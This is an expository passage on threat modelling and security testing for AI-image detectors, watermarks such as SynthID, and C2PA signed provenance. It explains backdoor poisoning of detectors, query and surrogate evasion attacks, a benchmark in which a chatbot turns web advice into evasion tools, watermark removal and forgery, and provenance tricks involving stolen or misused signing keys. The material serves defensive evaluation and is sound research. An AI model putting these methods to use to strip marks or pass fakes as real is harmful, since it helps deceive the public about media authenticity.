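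In the false-label experiment, the trigger made genuine faces look fake to the detector because the team had put it on real faces labelled "fake". The attacker also has to alter more of the dataset than the paper's 5% "poison rate", which counts only the images with the working trigger. To stop other passcodes from activating the backdoor, Yuan and colleagues put decoy patterns on half of the real images, bringing the altered share of the dataset to about 30%. An attacker could do this by supplying the whole dataset, but not by slipping a few pictures into a large web collection.

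### Queries, computing power and skill

Query budgets are especially restrictive for video. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors that examine each frame separately and return a score. They needed an average of 985 queries per frame, or 2,153 if the result also had to survive compression. At the lower figure, a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take almost 300,000 queries. At Google's limit of about ten checks a day, a single frame would take more than three months.

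Queries can also be risky for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload prohibited content, which would limit that account to one query.

Computing power is a weaker limit. In a second experiment, Abdullah and colleagues gave the attacker no access to the detectors. The attacker trained a surrogate detector and used it to adjust a face generator, which then changed features such as a person's expression. Each image took 39 seconds on a rented data-centre graphics processor, so $10 paid for about 840 images. With the most effective of three surrogates, the eight detectors lost between 12% and 88% of their recall. DCT, which had been the most robust to customised generators, lost the most.

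The price was low partly because the rules allowed the altered face to become a different person. That would suit an attacker who needs portraits for fake profiles, but not one who wants to show a particular politician taking a bribe.

Skill is harder to measure, and one skilled person can do the work for many others. Hussain and colleagues say that attacking a video frame by frame takes significant expertise, so they also looked for a single pattern that anyone could add to every frame of any video. With changes limited to 40 steps in 255, each pattern always fooled the detector it was made for, and fooled three other detectors between 20% and 94.5% of the time, but the changes were more visible. Eddoubi and colleagues attribute the shortage of security tests to the effort of making attacked images, and published a ready-made set for other evaluators. Certification schemes combine time,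 skill and equipment into one score, called the attack potential.

### Convincing people

A fake that gets past the detector still has to persuade its audience. This rules out changes that hide the important part of the picture, but perhaps little else. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested 192 people, who had unlimited time and a high-resolution screen. Those who saw pictures of newsworthy subjects, such as wars and disasters, recognised 46.21% of the fakes in their original form, but only 23.26% after sharing and 29.17% after recapture. For everyday scenes, the figure fell from 64.87% to 46.93% after sharing and 41.98% after recapture.

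Rough processing therefore made the fakes more believable, at least to people who were choosing between "real" and "AI-generated". It also made those people less confident: they felt somewhat or very certain about 51.8% of their answers on original images, but only 22.7% on recaptured ones. A forger who wants viewers to share a picture immediately might care about that loss of confidence. Practice helped people recognise fakes. After seeing a few examples, the group with newsworthy subjects recognised 42.15% of the shared fakes.

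### Surviving compression

Platforms usually compress what people upload, which can remove the small pixel changes that many attacks depend on. In Hussain and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with a detector's full parameters fooled it on 99.85% of uncompressed frames, but on 58.46% after compression. Compression protected a second detector less, reducing the attacker's success rate from 98.15% to 92.72%.

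This defence largely failed once the attacker planned for it. When Hussain and colleagues designed the changes to withstand processing, the success rate on compressed frames rose to about 98% for the first detector and over 99% for the second. The changes had to be larger. For the first detector, the biggest change in a frame rose from about 1 step in 255 to about 3. Those changes still worked on 80.39% and 90.50% of frames after much heavier compression in H.264, a common video format.

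That study is five years old and covers detectors of swapped or manipulated faces, but newer results on AI-generated images are consistent with it. Demchenko and colleagues found that their attack on training-free detectors significantly reduced the detectors' performance even after the images went through realistic degradation.

Compression can also hide the traces of a fake, so an operator can't count on it to help the defence. A forger who relies on a generator unfamiliar to the detector adds no fine pattern of pixel changes that compression could destroy.

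### An unskilled attacker with a chatbot

Most of these attackers have the skills and resources of a machine-learning researcher. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead models someone with no forensic training and no graphics processor who wants an AI-generated image to pass as real. This person can search the public web for advice and ask a chatbot to turn it into image-processing programs that run on an ordinary computer. They can submit images to a detector and see whether it labels them "real" or "AI-generated", but they don't know which detector it is and never see a score.

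The team imitated this person with an automated system that collected 220 public sources, including forum threads, photography tutorials and software pages. Some discussed evasion, while others only described ordinary editing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, extracted 169 distinct methods and turned 156 of them into working tools. The team checked that each tool ran and changed the image without distorting it too much, but used no feedback from the detectors to build or repair the tools. A chatbot thus provided most of the programming skill, and current chatbots would probably do better.

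The test images came from five generators, including Midjourney and GPT Image 2. The team gave each generator the same 21 prompts and kept the best of three results per prompt, for a total of 105 images. For every tool and image, GPT-4o-mini proposed five settings in advance. The team discarded any version that scored below 0.75 on structural similarity, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. A tool succeeded on an image if the detector had flagged the original and at least one of the remaining versions passed as real.

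The first four detectors in the table process both images and text, and the other two are conventional classifiers. The last column gives the share of caught fakes for which at least one combination of eight selected tools worked.

| Detector | Fakes caught before the attack | Average tool | Best tool | Any combination of eight tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 of 105 | 3.22% | 45.54% | 100% |
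| SIDA-13B | 99 of 105 | 4.84% | 25.25% | Over 80% |
| FakeShield | 64 of 105 | 11.60% | 46.88% | Over 95% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 72 of 105 | 21.87% | 66.67% | Over 95% |
| CommForensics | 48 of 105 | 21.77% | 95.83% | 100% |
| AIDE | 85 of 105 | 23.10% | 100% | 100% |

The "average tool" column comes closest to showing how well this attacker would do by following one piece of advice picked at random, although it still allows five versions of each image. The best tool did far better, but which tool was best depended on the detector. The attacker doesn't know which detector they face, so they would have to find the right tool by trial and error.

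The last column describes a much more persistent attacker. Eight tools form 255 combinations, and five settings for each give up to 1,275 versions of one image. At ten checks a day, trying them all would take about four months. The team had also chosen the eight tools because they had worked on these same images, which an attacker could not have done in advance. Li, Jiang and colleagues say that the figures measure whether any of the candidate versions works, and do not imply that an attacker would reliably evade detection on the first attempt.

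For every detector, the best of 156 web-derived tools beat the best of six image-processing methods from the research literature. This comparison favors the web tools because there are many more of them. But between 3 and 25 of them beat the best published method on each detector, so the result doesn't depend on a single tool.

The similarity filter is only a rough substitute for a viewer, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee a natural-looking picture. But it did limit how much processing the attacker could apply. When the team applied tools in sequence, the attack worked best with four tools against FakeVLM and three against SIDA-13B. Longer sequences did worse, partly because more of their output failed the filter. The share of versions that passed fell from about four in five after two tools to two in five after all eight.

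## What changes for watermarks and signed provenance?

Watermarks and signed provenance work only if someone acts before publication, using a secret such as a watermark key or the private key for a signing certificate. This gives attackers new options. They can try to steal the secret, misuse the device that holds it, or choose a generator that adds no mark, as Young and colleagues expect people to do when making malicious content with open-source models.

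Adding the mark in advance also makes design mistakes harder to fix. Google can update its SynthID detector at any time, but images already in circulation keep their original watermark. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. *SynthID-Image* therefore puts more weight on threats that designers can address at the embedding stage, and notes that new versions of the system may inherit weaknesses from old ones.

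### What a watermark attacker can get hold of

A watermarking system has several parts, and an attacker may have access to some and not others. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, distinguish eight kinds of access, which fall into five groups:

| Access to | Kinds of access | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images | Images that carry the watermark | Material to alter, and examples to study |
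| Unmarked images | Images from the same generator without the watermark | A comparison that may show what the watermark adds |
| The generator | A similar model; or the real one's parameters | A way to remake an image without the mark; or full control of the generator |
| The embedder | An understanding of how it works; or the power to mark images with any message and key | A better idea of what to look for; or direct evidence of how a key changes an image |
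| The detector | Yes/no answers; or scores and decoded messages | A way to check whether a change worked; or to see how far it got |

In this scheme, the unmarked images can show different scenes from the marked ones. An attacker with exact pairs, meaning the same image before and after marking, can calculate what the watermark changed at every pixel. If a pixel value is 120 before and 122 after, the watermark added 2. *SynthID-Image* lists pairs as a separate capability because they make attacks much easier on systems that mark finished images, such as SynthID. Google trained SynthID to fit each watermark to its image, so a pattern taken from one image is less likely to work on another.

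The survey has no separate category for a stolen key. Someone who stole the operator's key might be able to mark images in the operator's name. If they also had the detection software, they could check those images privately, with no query limit.

Cao and colleagues list the access that 16 published attacks needed, nine to remove watermarks and seven to forge them. Only two of the 16 used answers from the detector, and one removal attack needed just marked images. None of the seven forgery attacks needed the key, but all of them used marked images together with unmarked images, a similar generator or both. Keeping the key secret therefore isn't always enough to prevent forgery, though these attacks were tested on particular watermarks and don't show that every scheme can be forged.

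### Removal and forgery are separate properties

Cao and colleagues define a watermark as resistant to removal if the detector almost never misses it after any change from a specified set. They define it as resistant to forgery if an attacker with limited computing power and no key has almost no chance of producing an image that the detector accepts. Unlike the removal definition, the forgery definition has no perturbation budget, because a forger can start from any picture.

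The survey calls these properties "robustness" and "security", so a watermark that anyone can remove could still count as "secure" in the survey's sense. *SynthID-Image* instead follows Böhme and Kirchner's usage, in which security covers all deliberate attacks, including removal.

A defence against forgery can make removal easier. *SynthID-Image* suggests accepting an image as Google's only if it carries the right watermark and also matches a stored fingerprint of an image that Google's generator produced. A forger then has to defeat both checks, but someone who wants to hide an image's origin has to defeat only one. Suppose that attacks of either kind succeed against the watermark check 20% of the time and against the fingerprint check 10% of the time, independently of each other:

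| Operator's rule | Forgery succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Require both signs | 2% | 28% |
| Accept either sign | 28% | 2% |

A watermark that identifies individual users also needs a very low rate of accidental matches. If an unmarked image has a probability p of matching any given user's code by chance, it matches at least one of N users with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, this is about 0.1% for 1,000 users but 63% for a million. An evaluator should measure this rate before running a forgery test, since an attacker who doesn't care which user is incriminated will get some matches by chance.

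### Why a public detector can help an attacker

Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but they can't use that key to sign anything. Watermarks often lack this separation. In Cao and colleagues' general model, the embedder and the detector share one secret key. The operator therefore can't simply publish the detector and instead lets people submit images and see the results, which leaves the detector open to oracle attacks.

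An attacker trying to remove a watermark can learn from each of the detector's answers whether a change was large enough, and so look for the smallest change that works. An attacker without these answers has to guess, and may either leave the watermark detectable or damage the picture more than necessary. A forger can use the same answers to learn when an unmarked image starts to pass as marked.

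As with forensic detectors, scores help attackers more than yes/no answers do, and a decoded message can help even more. SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, carries a 136-bit message. If a detector displayed all the bits, an attacker who knew the original message could see which ones a change had flipped.

A public detector also rules out one of the protections in the survey, because it tells anyone whether an image is marked. Ideally, only someone with the key could tell, so attackers wouldn't know which images to study or whether an attack had worked.

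Young and colleagues distinguish three kinds of watermark: private ones, which only a small group such as an operator's staff can read, restricted ones for licensed partners, and public ones. They say an operator should add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public. If the public detector reads one watermark and an internal detector reads another, attackers get no feedback on the second. Query limits also help, but they would not affect the 14 attacks in the survey that did not query the detector.

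### The attacker in Google's threat model

*SynthID-Image* describes attackers by their objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Their main objectives are to remove or forge watermarks. They may also try to steal the models, extract secret keys or change the embedded message, usually as a step towards removal or forgery. Their capabilities include access to the models, secrets, and pairs of marked and unmarked images, as well as queries and computing power.

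Which of these attackers matter depends on how Google deploys the system:

| Deployment | What people outside Google can get | Effect on the threats |
|---|---|---|
| Internal service | Marked images, and sometimes answers from the detector | Smallest range of possible attacks |
| Service for other companies | Customers get pairs and possibly secrets, and may open the detector to their own users | More ways to attack, and messages must tell customers apart |
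| Open models | The embedder, the detector or both | Removal is easy, so forgery matters more |

The paper calls removal "less relevant" for open models because attackers can remove the watermark so easily. This may be sensible for setting research priorities, but a company that treated removal this way would also have to stop claiming that its watermark is hard to remove. Releasing an open model can also weaken the watermark on a closed model from the same family, since attackers can use the open model as a surrogate.

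Google's team says that perfect security is impossible. It tests against stronger attackers than it expects to meet, but its main goal is to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. That would deter someone who wants to strip watermarks from millions of images, but someone who needs a single unmarked picture for an election hoax might be willing to pay for one attack.

The paper's main experiments measure how well watermarks survive ordinary changes to an image, not changes that an attacker designed to defeat them. The experiments applied 30 common changes, such as cropping, compression and colour filters, to 10,000 images, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% at the most severe setting, which the paper calls "worst". The best of seven rival models detected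 90.62% and 83.37%. These results are good evidence of robustness in Böhme and Kirchner's sense, but they don't measure how often any attacker in the threat model would succeed.

### The NeurIPS 2024 removal challenge

*Erasing the Invisible*, a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested deliberate watermark removal. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks, which differed in what the attacker was assumed to know. In the "beige-box" track, contestants knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters. In the black-box track, they had no prior knowledge of the watermark. Each track had 300 watermarked images, and contestants had to reduce the share that the detector still flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1% while preserving image quality.

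Contestants could also check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day, so even those in the black-box track had more than no access. But the leaderboard scored whole submissions, so they learned much less from it than they would have from a detector that returned a separate result for each image.

Young and colleagues cite the winning entry as an example of near-perfect removal with minimal loss of quality. They conclude that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks.

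Knowing the algorithm also gave the beige-box attackers access to data, which the track's definition doesn't suggest. One of the watermarks, StegaStamp, has a publicly available model, so anyone who knows it is in use can mark their own images and produce as many pairs of original and marked images as they want. Shamshad and colleagues trained a removal model for StegaStamp on such pairs. The contest didn't test forgery.

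### An impossibility theorem and its premises

A contest can only show that particular watermarks fail. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a result about watermarks for generated content in general. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the output. They proved that no watermark is strong against an attacker with two abilities:

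- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

These premises are a threat model. The attacker wants to remove the watermark and doesn't need to know the key or the type of watermark. The attack relies only on the ability to alter outputs and judge the results.

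In the proof, the attacker repeatedly makes random changes and undoes any that lower the quality. Neither the changes nor the quality judgements depend on the watermark key. After enough steps, the result is almost independent of the output the attacker started from, so the detector flags it about as often as it mistakenly flags unmarked content.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good pictures as possible responses, and the secret key marks ten of them. The generator always produces one of the ten. An attacker who makes random changes until all 1,000 pictures are equally likely will end on a marked one only 1% of the time. But if the changes can reach only 12 pictures, including all ten marked ones, the attacker will still end on a marked one 83% of the time.

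A defender could therefore dispute the premise that the changes can reach practically every good output. The premise is plausible for someone who wants an attractive landscape and doesn't care which one, but a forger who needs a particular politician in a particular room has far fewer acceptable pictures to move between. A watermark might survive if all of those pictures shared it, although the defender would have to build it into features the forger can't give up.

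The premise about judging quality is harder to dispute, because AI models can do much of the judging. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also used the attack to remove existing text and image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

The theorem rules out a guarantee against removal, but watermarks can still be useful. An attack that is efficient in the mathematical sense may cost more than most people would spend on a picture, which is enough to meet Google's stated goal. The theorem covers only removal, so it doesn't imply that anyone can forge a watermark.

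### What C2PA assumes about attackers

Signed provenance protects against forgery much better than watermarks do. A C2PA manifest contains a hash of the file, and if an attacker changes the protected content, the hash no longer matches. The attacker can't sign a corrected manifest in the original signer's name without the private key.

The threat model in C2PA's *Security Considerations* assumes that the signature is strong and excludes attacks by quantum computers. It assumes that attackers can read all public files and their manifests, use signing software as ordinary customers and publish to a large audience. It also assumes that they don't have anyone's private keys, though they may try to get them. The document describes threats but doesn't estimate how likely or serious they are.

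Most of the threats get around the signature instead of breaking it:

| What the attacker does | What happens when someone checks the file |
|---|---|
| Changes or deletes part of the manifest | The validator detects it |
| Moves a manifest to a different file | The validator detects it |
| Removes the whole manifest | The validator has nothing to check |
| Signs with a stolen or wrongly issued key | The file passes, at least until the certificate is revoked |
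| Gets a legitimate product to sign something false | The file passes |

Removing the whole manifest is therefore safer for the attacker than tampering with part of it. C2PA suggests keeping copies of manifests in an online repository, where a validator can find them using a watermark or a soft hash. But this makes forgery without a key possible again, because an attacker who can give a false picture the same soft hash as a genuine one may get the genuine picture's manifest attached to it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that ordinary recompression already gives operators a reason to use these looser links, because it breaks the exact hash even when the picture looks the same.

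A stolen key lets the attacker impersonate only its owner, but revoking the key's certificate may also invalidate genuine files from other users who share the key. If the certificate can't be revoked, C2PA may have to remove the authority behind it from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on that authority.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *C2PA Threat Modeling*, a critique of an earlier version of the document, points out that the stolen-key threat contradicts the assumption that attackers have no private keys. Evaluators need this resolved to know whether a validator that mishandles a stolen key has failed or has faced an attacker outside its threat model. Shostack also asks for a list of "accepted dangers", such as confusion between two people both called John Smith. Without one, readers can't tell whether C2PA has accepted a danger or overlooked it.

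The critique also describes a goal other than fooling the tool, which is to use provenance data to work out that the same person took two photographs. This could endanger a journalist or activist. The current document does cover attempts to identify the person who made a file.

### When validators accept what they should reject

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what happens after a certificate has been compromised. The test used an AI image that Adam Horshack had made a Nikon camera sign. Nikon had since revoked the camera's certificate, but Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

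C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking a server about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. It also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which Golaszewski and colleagues say would be better for privacy. The Nikon case shows that Shostack's point about stolen keys matters in practice. The camera itself produced the false signature, so an attacker can create a file that only a revocation check would catch without violating C2PA's assumption about private keys.

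The team also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and the validators displayed the new date without any warning. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so the signature doesn't protect it. C2PA lists this threat and suggests adding another signature that covers the original timestamp.

In another test, the researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The phone had put the location in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, and a validator displayed the false location. This is consistent with C2PA's claim to protect only the parts that the hash covers. But Golaszewski and colleagues think a provenance system should meet a stronger goal and detect a change anywhere in the file. People who see a location next to a valid signature will probably assume that the signature covers it.

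Golaszewski and colleagues analyzed version 2.2 of the specification in detail. Version 2.3 (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but the researchers say version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Security levels for signing devices

The attacker may also own the device that signs the media. C2PA gives the example of someone who feeds false data into a camera between the lens and the processor, so that the camera signs a scene it never captured. A simpler attack is to photograph a high-definition television. The camera then works correctly and signs a real photograph of a misleading picture.

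Young and colleagues consider cloud services the safest place to sign, because their administrators have good reason to keep them secure. The owner of a personal computer can usually change any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are easier to secure because they can check whether someone has tampered with the operating system or the signing program.

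A valid signature used to look the same whether it came from a well-protected service or a poorly protected laptop. With version 2.3, C2PA's conformance programme began to define and enforce security levels for signing certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two "assurance levels", with level 2 giving more confidence that a product signs only what its makers intended. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones. Validators can read the level from the certificate. A product's design determines its maximum level, but an individual copy may get a certificate with a lower one.

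The levels are only as reliable as the process that assigns them. Applicants describe their product's security in a standard template and provide evidence such as diagrams and documentation. Golaszewski and colleagues studied an early version of the programme and found that it certified products without a technical review. In January 2026, validators also had no guidance on how to show the levels to the public, and Young and colleagues worry that platforms will each do it differently. The levels also don't show whether a photographed scene was real, since even a perfect level 2 camera would sign a photograph of a television screen.

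### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Since each method has different weaknesses, Young and colleagues asked what a validator could conclude from all three together. They assumed that a secure online service had generated and signed the file, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint, and that databases linked the watermark and the fingerprint to the manifest. The manifest check then has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. The team identified 60 of the 75 combinations as possible after attacks and errors.

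Only 20 of the 60 support high confidence, and they all come down to one of two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest, and the hash in it matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Both situations depend on an exact hash match. The watermark can help the validator find a lost manifest, but it can't show that the file is unchanged. If someone strips the manifest and compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. Fingerprints never support high confidence on their own. So an attacker can easily destroy a high-confidence result, but creating a false one is much harder.

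Some combinations are far more common than others, so the share of files that give high-confidence results may differ from the share of combinations that do, which is 20 out of 60. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance information until more companies adopt C2PA.

High confidence here means only that the file is the one that was signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. Those statements are reliable only if the signing system is, so the team assumed a secure online service. An attacker with a stolen certificate could still carry out the reversal in which an AI image appears to come from a camera.

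In the procedure Young and colleagues propose, a validator that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't need to check the watermark. This saves time, but the validator could miss a contradiction between the two. For example, an attacker could sign an AI-generated picture as a photograph and leave the generator's watermark in place. A validator that stops at the manifest would report a camera photograph with high confidence, although the watermark could have shown that the picture was AI-generated.

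## How does a threat model become a test plan?

A threat model is ready for testing when an evaluator can look at any altered file and decide whether the rules allowed it and whether it counts as a success. "The attacker has black-box access" is too vague to decide either. In a usable plan, the attacker might be allowed to submit ten versions of each fake and see only the label, and would succeed if one version passes at the operator's usual threshold and still shows the same scene. The evaluator should set these rules before running any attack, because it is tempting afterwards to choose rules that make the tool look better.

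### The use, the harm and the attackers

Suppose a photo-sharing site runs a forensic detector on every upload to find AI-generated images that people post as photographs, and sends the flagged ones to human reviewers. The site's owners worry most about a fake news picture circulating without a label, so the test should mainly measure missed fakes. The number of images the reviewers can check limits the false positive rate. If users upload 50,000 genuine photographs a day, a rate of 1% sends 500 of them to review. A site that could review only 100 of them would need a rate of 0.2%, and a test at 1% wouldn't measure the detector as the site runs it.

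The evaluator next divides the likely attackers into tiers. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) does this for a detector of malicious Android apps, ranking five attackers by knowledge. The weakest submits malware unchanged. The second runs it through a commercial program that disguises code but wasn't designed to fool this detector. The third knows which features the detector examines and makes malware resemble harmless apps. The fourth also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate detector, and the strongest has the real detector's parameters. Demontis and colleagues thought this last attacker unlikely in practice, but included it to find out how far performance could fall.

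They also chose which changes to allow based on what malware can tolerate without breaking. Adding unused code to an app is generally safe, while removing code can break it, so they tested attackers who could only add features separately from attackers who could also remove them. A forger who crops a picture of a politician taking a bribe is similarly constrained, because the politician has to stay in the picture.

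For the photo site, three tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Access | Permitted changes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | None | Cropping, resizing, compression and ordinary filters | One upload per fake |
| Surrogate | Public detectors, but no queries to the site's own | At most 8 steps in 255 per pixel value | One upload per fake |
| Insider | The detector's parameters and threshold | At most 8 steps in 255 per pixel value | Unlimited private trials, then one upload |

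In all three tiers, an attack succeeds if the detector flagged the original fake but passes the altered one, and people still recognise the same scene. The surrogate and insider tiers have the same perturbation budget, so any difference between their results comes from what the attacker knows and can try out in private.

### Fix the threshold before attacking

The evaluator sets the threshold using genuine images reserved for that purpose, then keeps it fixed. This requires many images, because even 1,000 give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If 10 of those 1,000 score above the threshold, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

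Testing at a fixed threshold can reveal failures that don't show up in summary measures. In the first section's example of eight images, a threshold of 0.50 missed one of the four fakes, and the AUC was 15/16. If a change in processing halved every score, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but all four fakes would score below 0.50 and pass.

*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) makes this point about detectors of fake speech. Researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes. Finding that threshold requires the correct labels for the test set, which an operator doesn't have. *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) acknowledges this, and uses the EER to measure how well a detector separates real images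 from fake ones regardless of the threshold. That is reasonable in research, but it doesn't show how a deployed detector would perform. The speech paper instead fixes the threshold on one dataset and reports both kinds of error on another.

In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), researchers set the thresholds of audio detectors using one method of faking speech. When they kept those thresholds for other methods, the false positive rate rose above 70%. The paper concludes that operators must recalibrate whenever the method changes. But operators can do that only after they notice the change, so a test should include the result at the old threshold.

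Biggio and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that checked both a face and a fingerprint. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. At the same threshold, an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face would get in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Even so, platforms that combine several detectors may be wrong to expect that an attacker must beat them all.

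### Building the attacked test set

Biggio and colleagues also give a general procedure for testing a classifier under attack. The evaluator defines the attack scenario, works out how it would change the data, builds training and test sets to match, and then measures performance in the usual way. They build each set one item at a time:

1. Choose whether the item is genuine or fake, in the proportions that would hold during the attack.
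2. Choose whether the attacker has altered it, according to the share of that class the attacker controls.
3. Draw an item at random from the matching pool, such as altered fakes or untouched genuine photographs.

In symbols, p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A), where Y is the item's class, A is whether the attacker altered it, and X is its features. The unaltered items come from ordinary data and the altered ones from simulated attacks. If 10% of uploads are fakes and attackers alter a fifth of those fakes, a test set of 10,000 items will contain about 9,000 genuine photographs, 800 unaltered fakes and 200 altered ones.

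This gives the tool's performance at one strength of attack. Biggio and colleagues repeat the test with increasingly strong attacks and plot the results as a security evaluation curve. They tried this on eight spam filters, each pairing one of two learning algorithms with one of four vocabulary sizes. The attacker knew everything about each filter and could add or disguise a limited number of words in every spam email. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter clearly beat the others. All eight failed completely once the attacker could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

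The attacked images that Eddoubi and colleagues released produce similar curves for forensic detectors. The table gives the AUCs of five detectors that played no part in preparing the attack, by the largest permitted change to each pixel value:

| Detector | No attack | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
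| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DDA is the best of the five without an attack but is already well behind DDD at 8 steps. AIDE and OmniAID have similar scores at the start but very different ones by the end. A buyer could not predict either result from the first column alone.

The curve's horizontal axis can be any limit on the attacker. In Biggio and colleagues' test of a network intrusion detector, it was the share of the training data made up of malicious samples planted by the attacker. One of the detector's two settings did slightly better without an attack but worse once that share reached about 1%. The other barely changed until the share passed 30%.

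### Who moves first

Suppose attackers publish a large batch of altered fakes before the photo site trains its detector. The site can add some of them to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise whatever they have in common. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn. Moving second is therefore a large advantage. If the site deploys its detector first, the attacker can tailor the changes to it, and the site has no fixed distribution to learn.

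Real attackers can usually wait until a detector is in use before designing an attack, but a test built from a fixed list of old attacks includes only those chosen before the detector was finished. Such a test overstates security, most obviously when the developer has trained the detector on the listed attacks. Even without that training, an attack tuned to older designs may fail against a new one because of problems an attacker could soon fix. For example, Demchenko and colleagues had to design two new attacks for training-free detectors, which work very differently from ordinary classifiers, and a list compiled earlier would have included neither.

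Old attacks still help find weak tools quickly. Running a detector on Eddoubi and colleagues' images takes less than an hour, and they regard failure as strong evidence that the detector isn't robust. They consider a good result inconclusive, since an attack designed for that detector might still succeed.

An evaluator therefore also needs adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again.

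An attack can be adaptive without being white-box. For example, an attacker in the surrogate tier might learn from a press release that the site's detector looks for unusual textures, and choose surrogates that do the same. The evaluator should look for the best attack within each tier's limits, not just the insider's.

This takes skill, and developers often do it badly on their own products. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences for machine-learning models, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that the process cannot be automated.

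### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the detector resists it or because the tester made a mistake, and both produce the same low success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, because an attacker who may use 16 steps can still use 8.
- With no limit on the changes, success should reach 100%, since the attacker could simply replace the fake with a genuine photograph.
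- An attacker with the detector's parameters should do at least as well as one without them.
- Doubling the number of rounds in which the attack refines its changes shouldn't make it more successful. If it does, the tester stopped too early.

Some of Eddoubi and colleagues' results fail these checks. With a limit of 32 steps, changes prepared on the detector RINE reduced RINE's AUC to 0.07, while changes prepared on the related detector DRCT-CLIP reduced it to 0.01. An attacker who had RINE's parameters could also have used DRCT-CLIP, so 0.07 isn't the worst case. The team limited the attack to ten rounds because longer attacks tend to transfer less well to other detectors. This limit suits a study of transfer attacks, but it may understate what an attacker with full access can do.

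### A worked example

Suppose the photo site's evaluator tests the detector on 1,000 fakes, with the threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate. All the numbers here are invented. The last column is the evaluator's guess at where the site's fakes come from.

| Tier | Fakes caught | Attack success | 95% interval | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 of 1,000 | – | – | 80% |
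| Casual | 810 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.2% to 12.1% | 15% |
| Surrogate | 450 of 1,000 | 50% | 46.7% to 53.3% | 4.9% |
| Insider | 20 of 1,000 | 97.8% | 96.6% to 98.6% | 0.1% |

The attack success rate covers only the 900 fakes that the detector caught without an attack. In the casual tier, 90 of those now pass, a success rate of 10% (90/900). The 100 fakes that the detector had already missed don't count as successes for any attacker. The false positive rate stays at 1% because these attackers alter only fakes.

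Weighting each tier by its share of the fakes gives the average detection rate:

0.80 × 90% + 0.15 × 81% + 0.049 × 45% + 0.001 × 2% ≈ 86%

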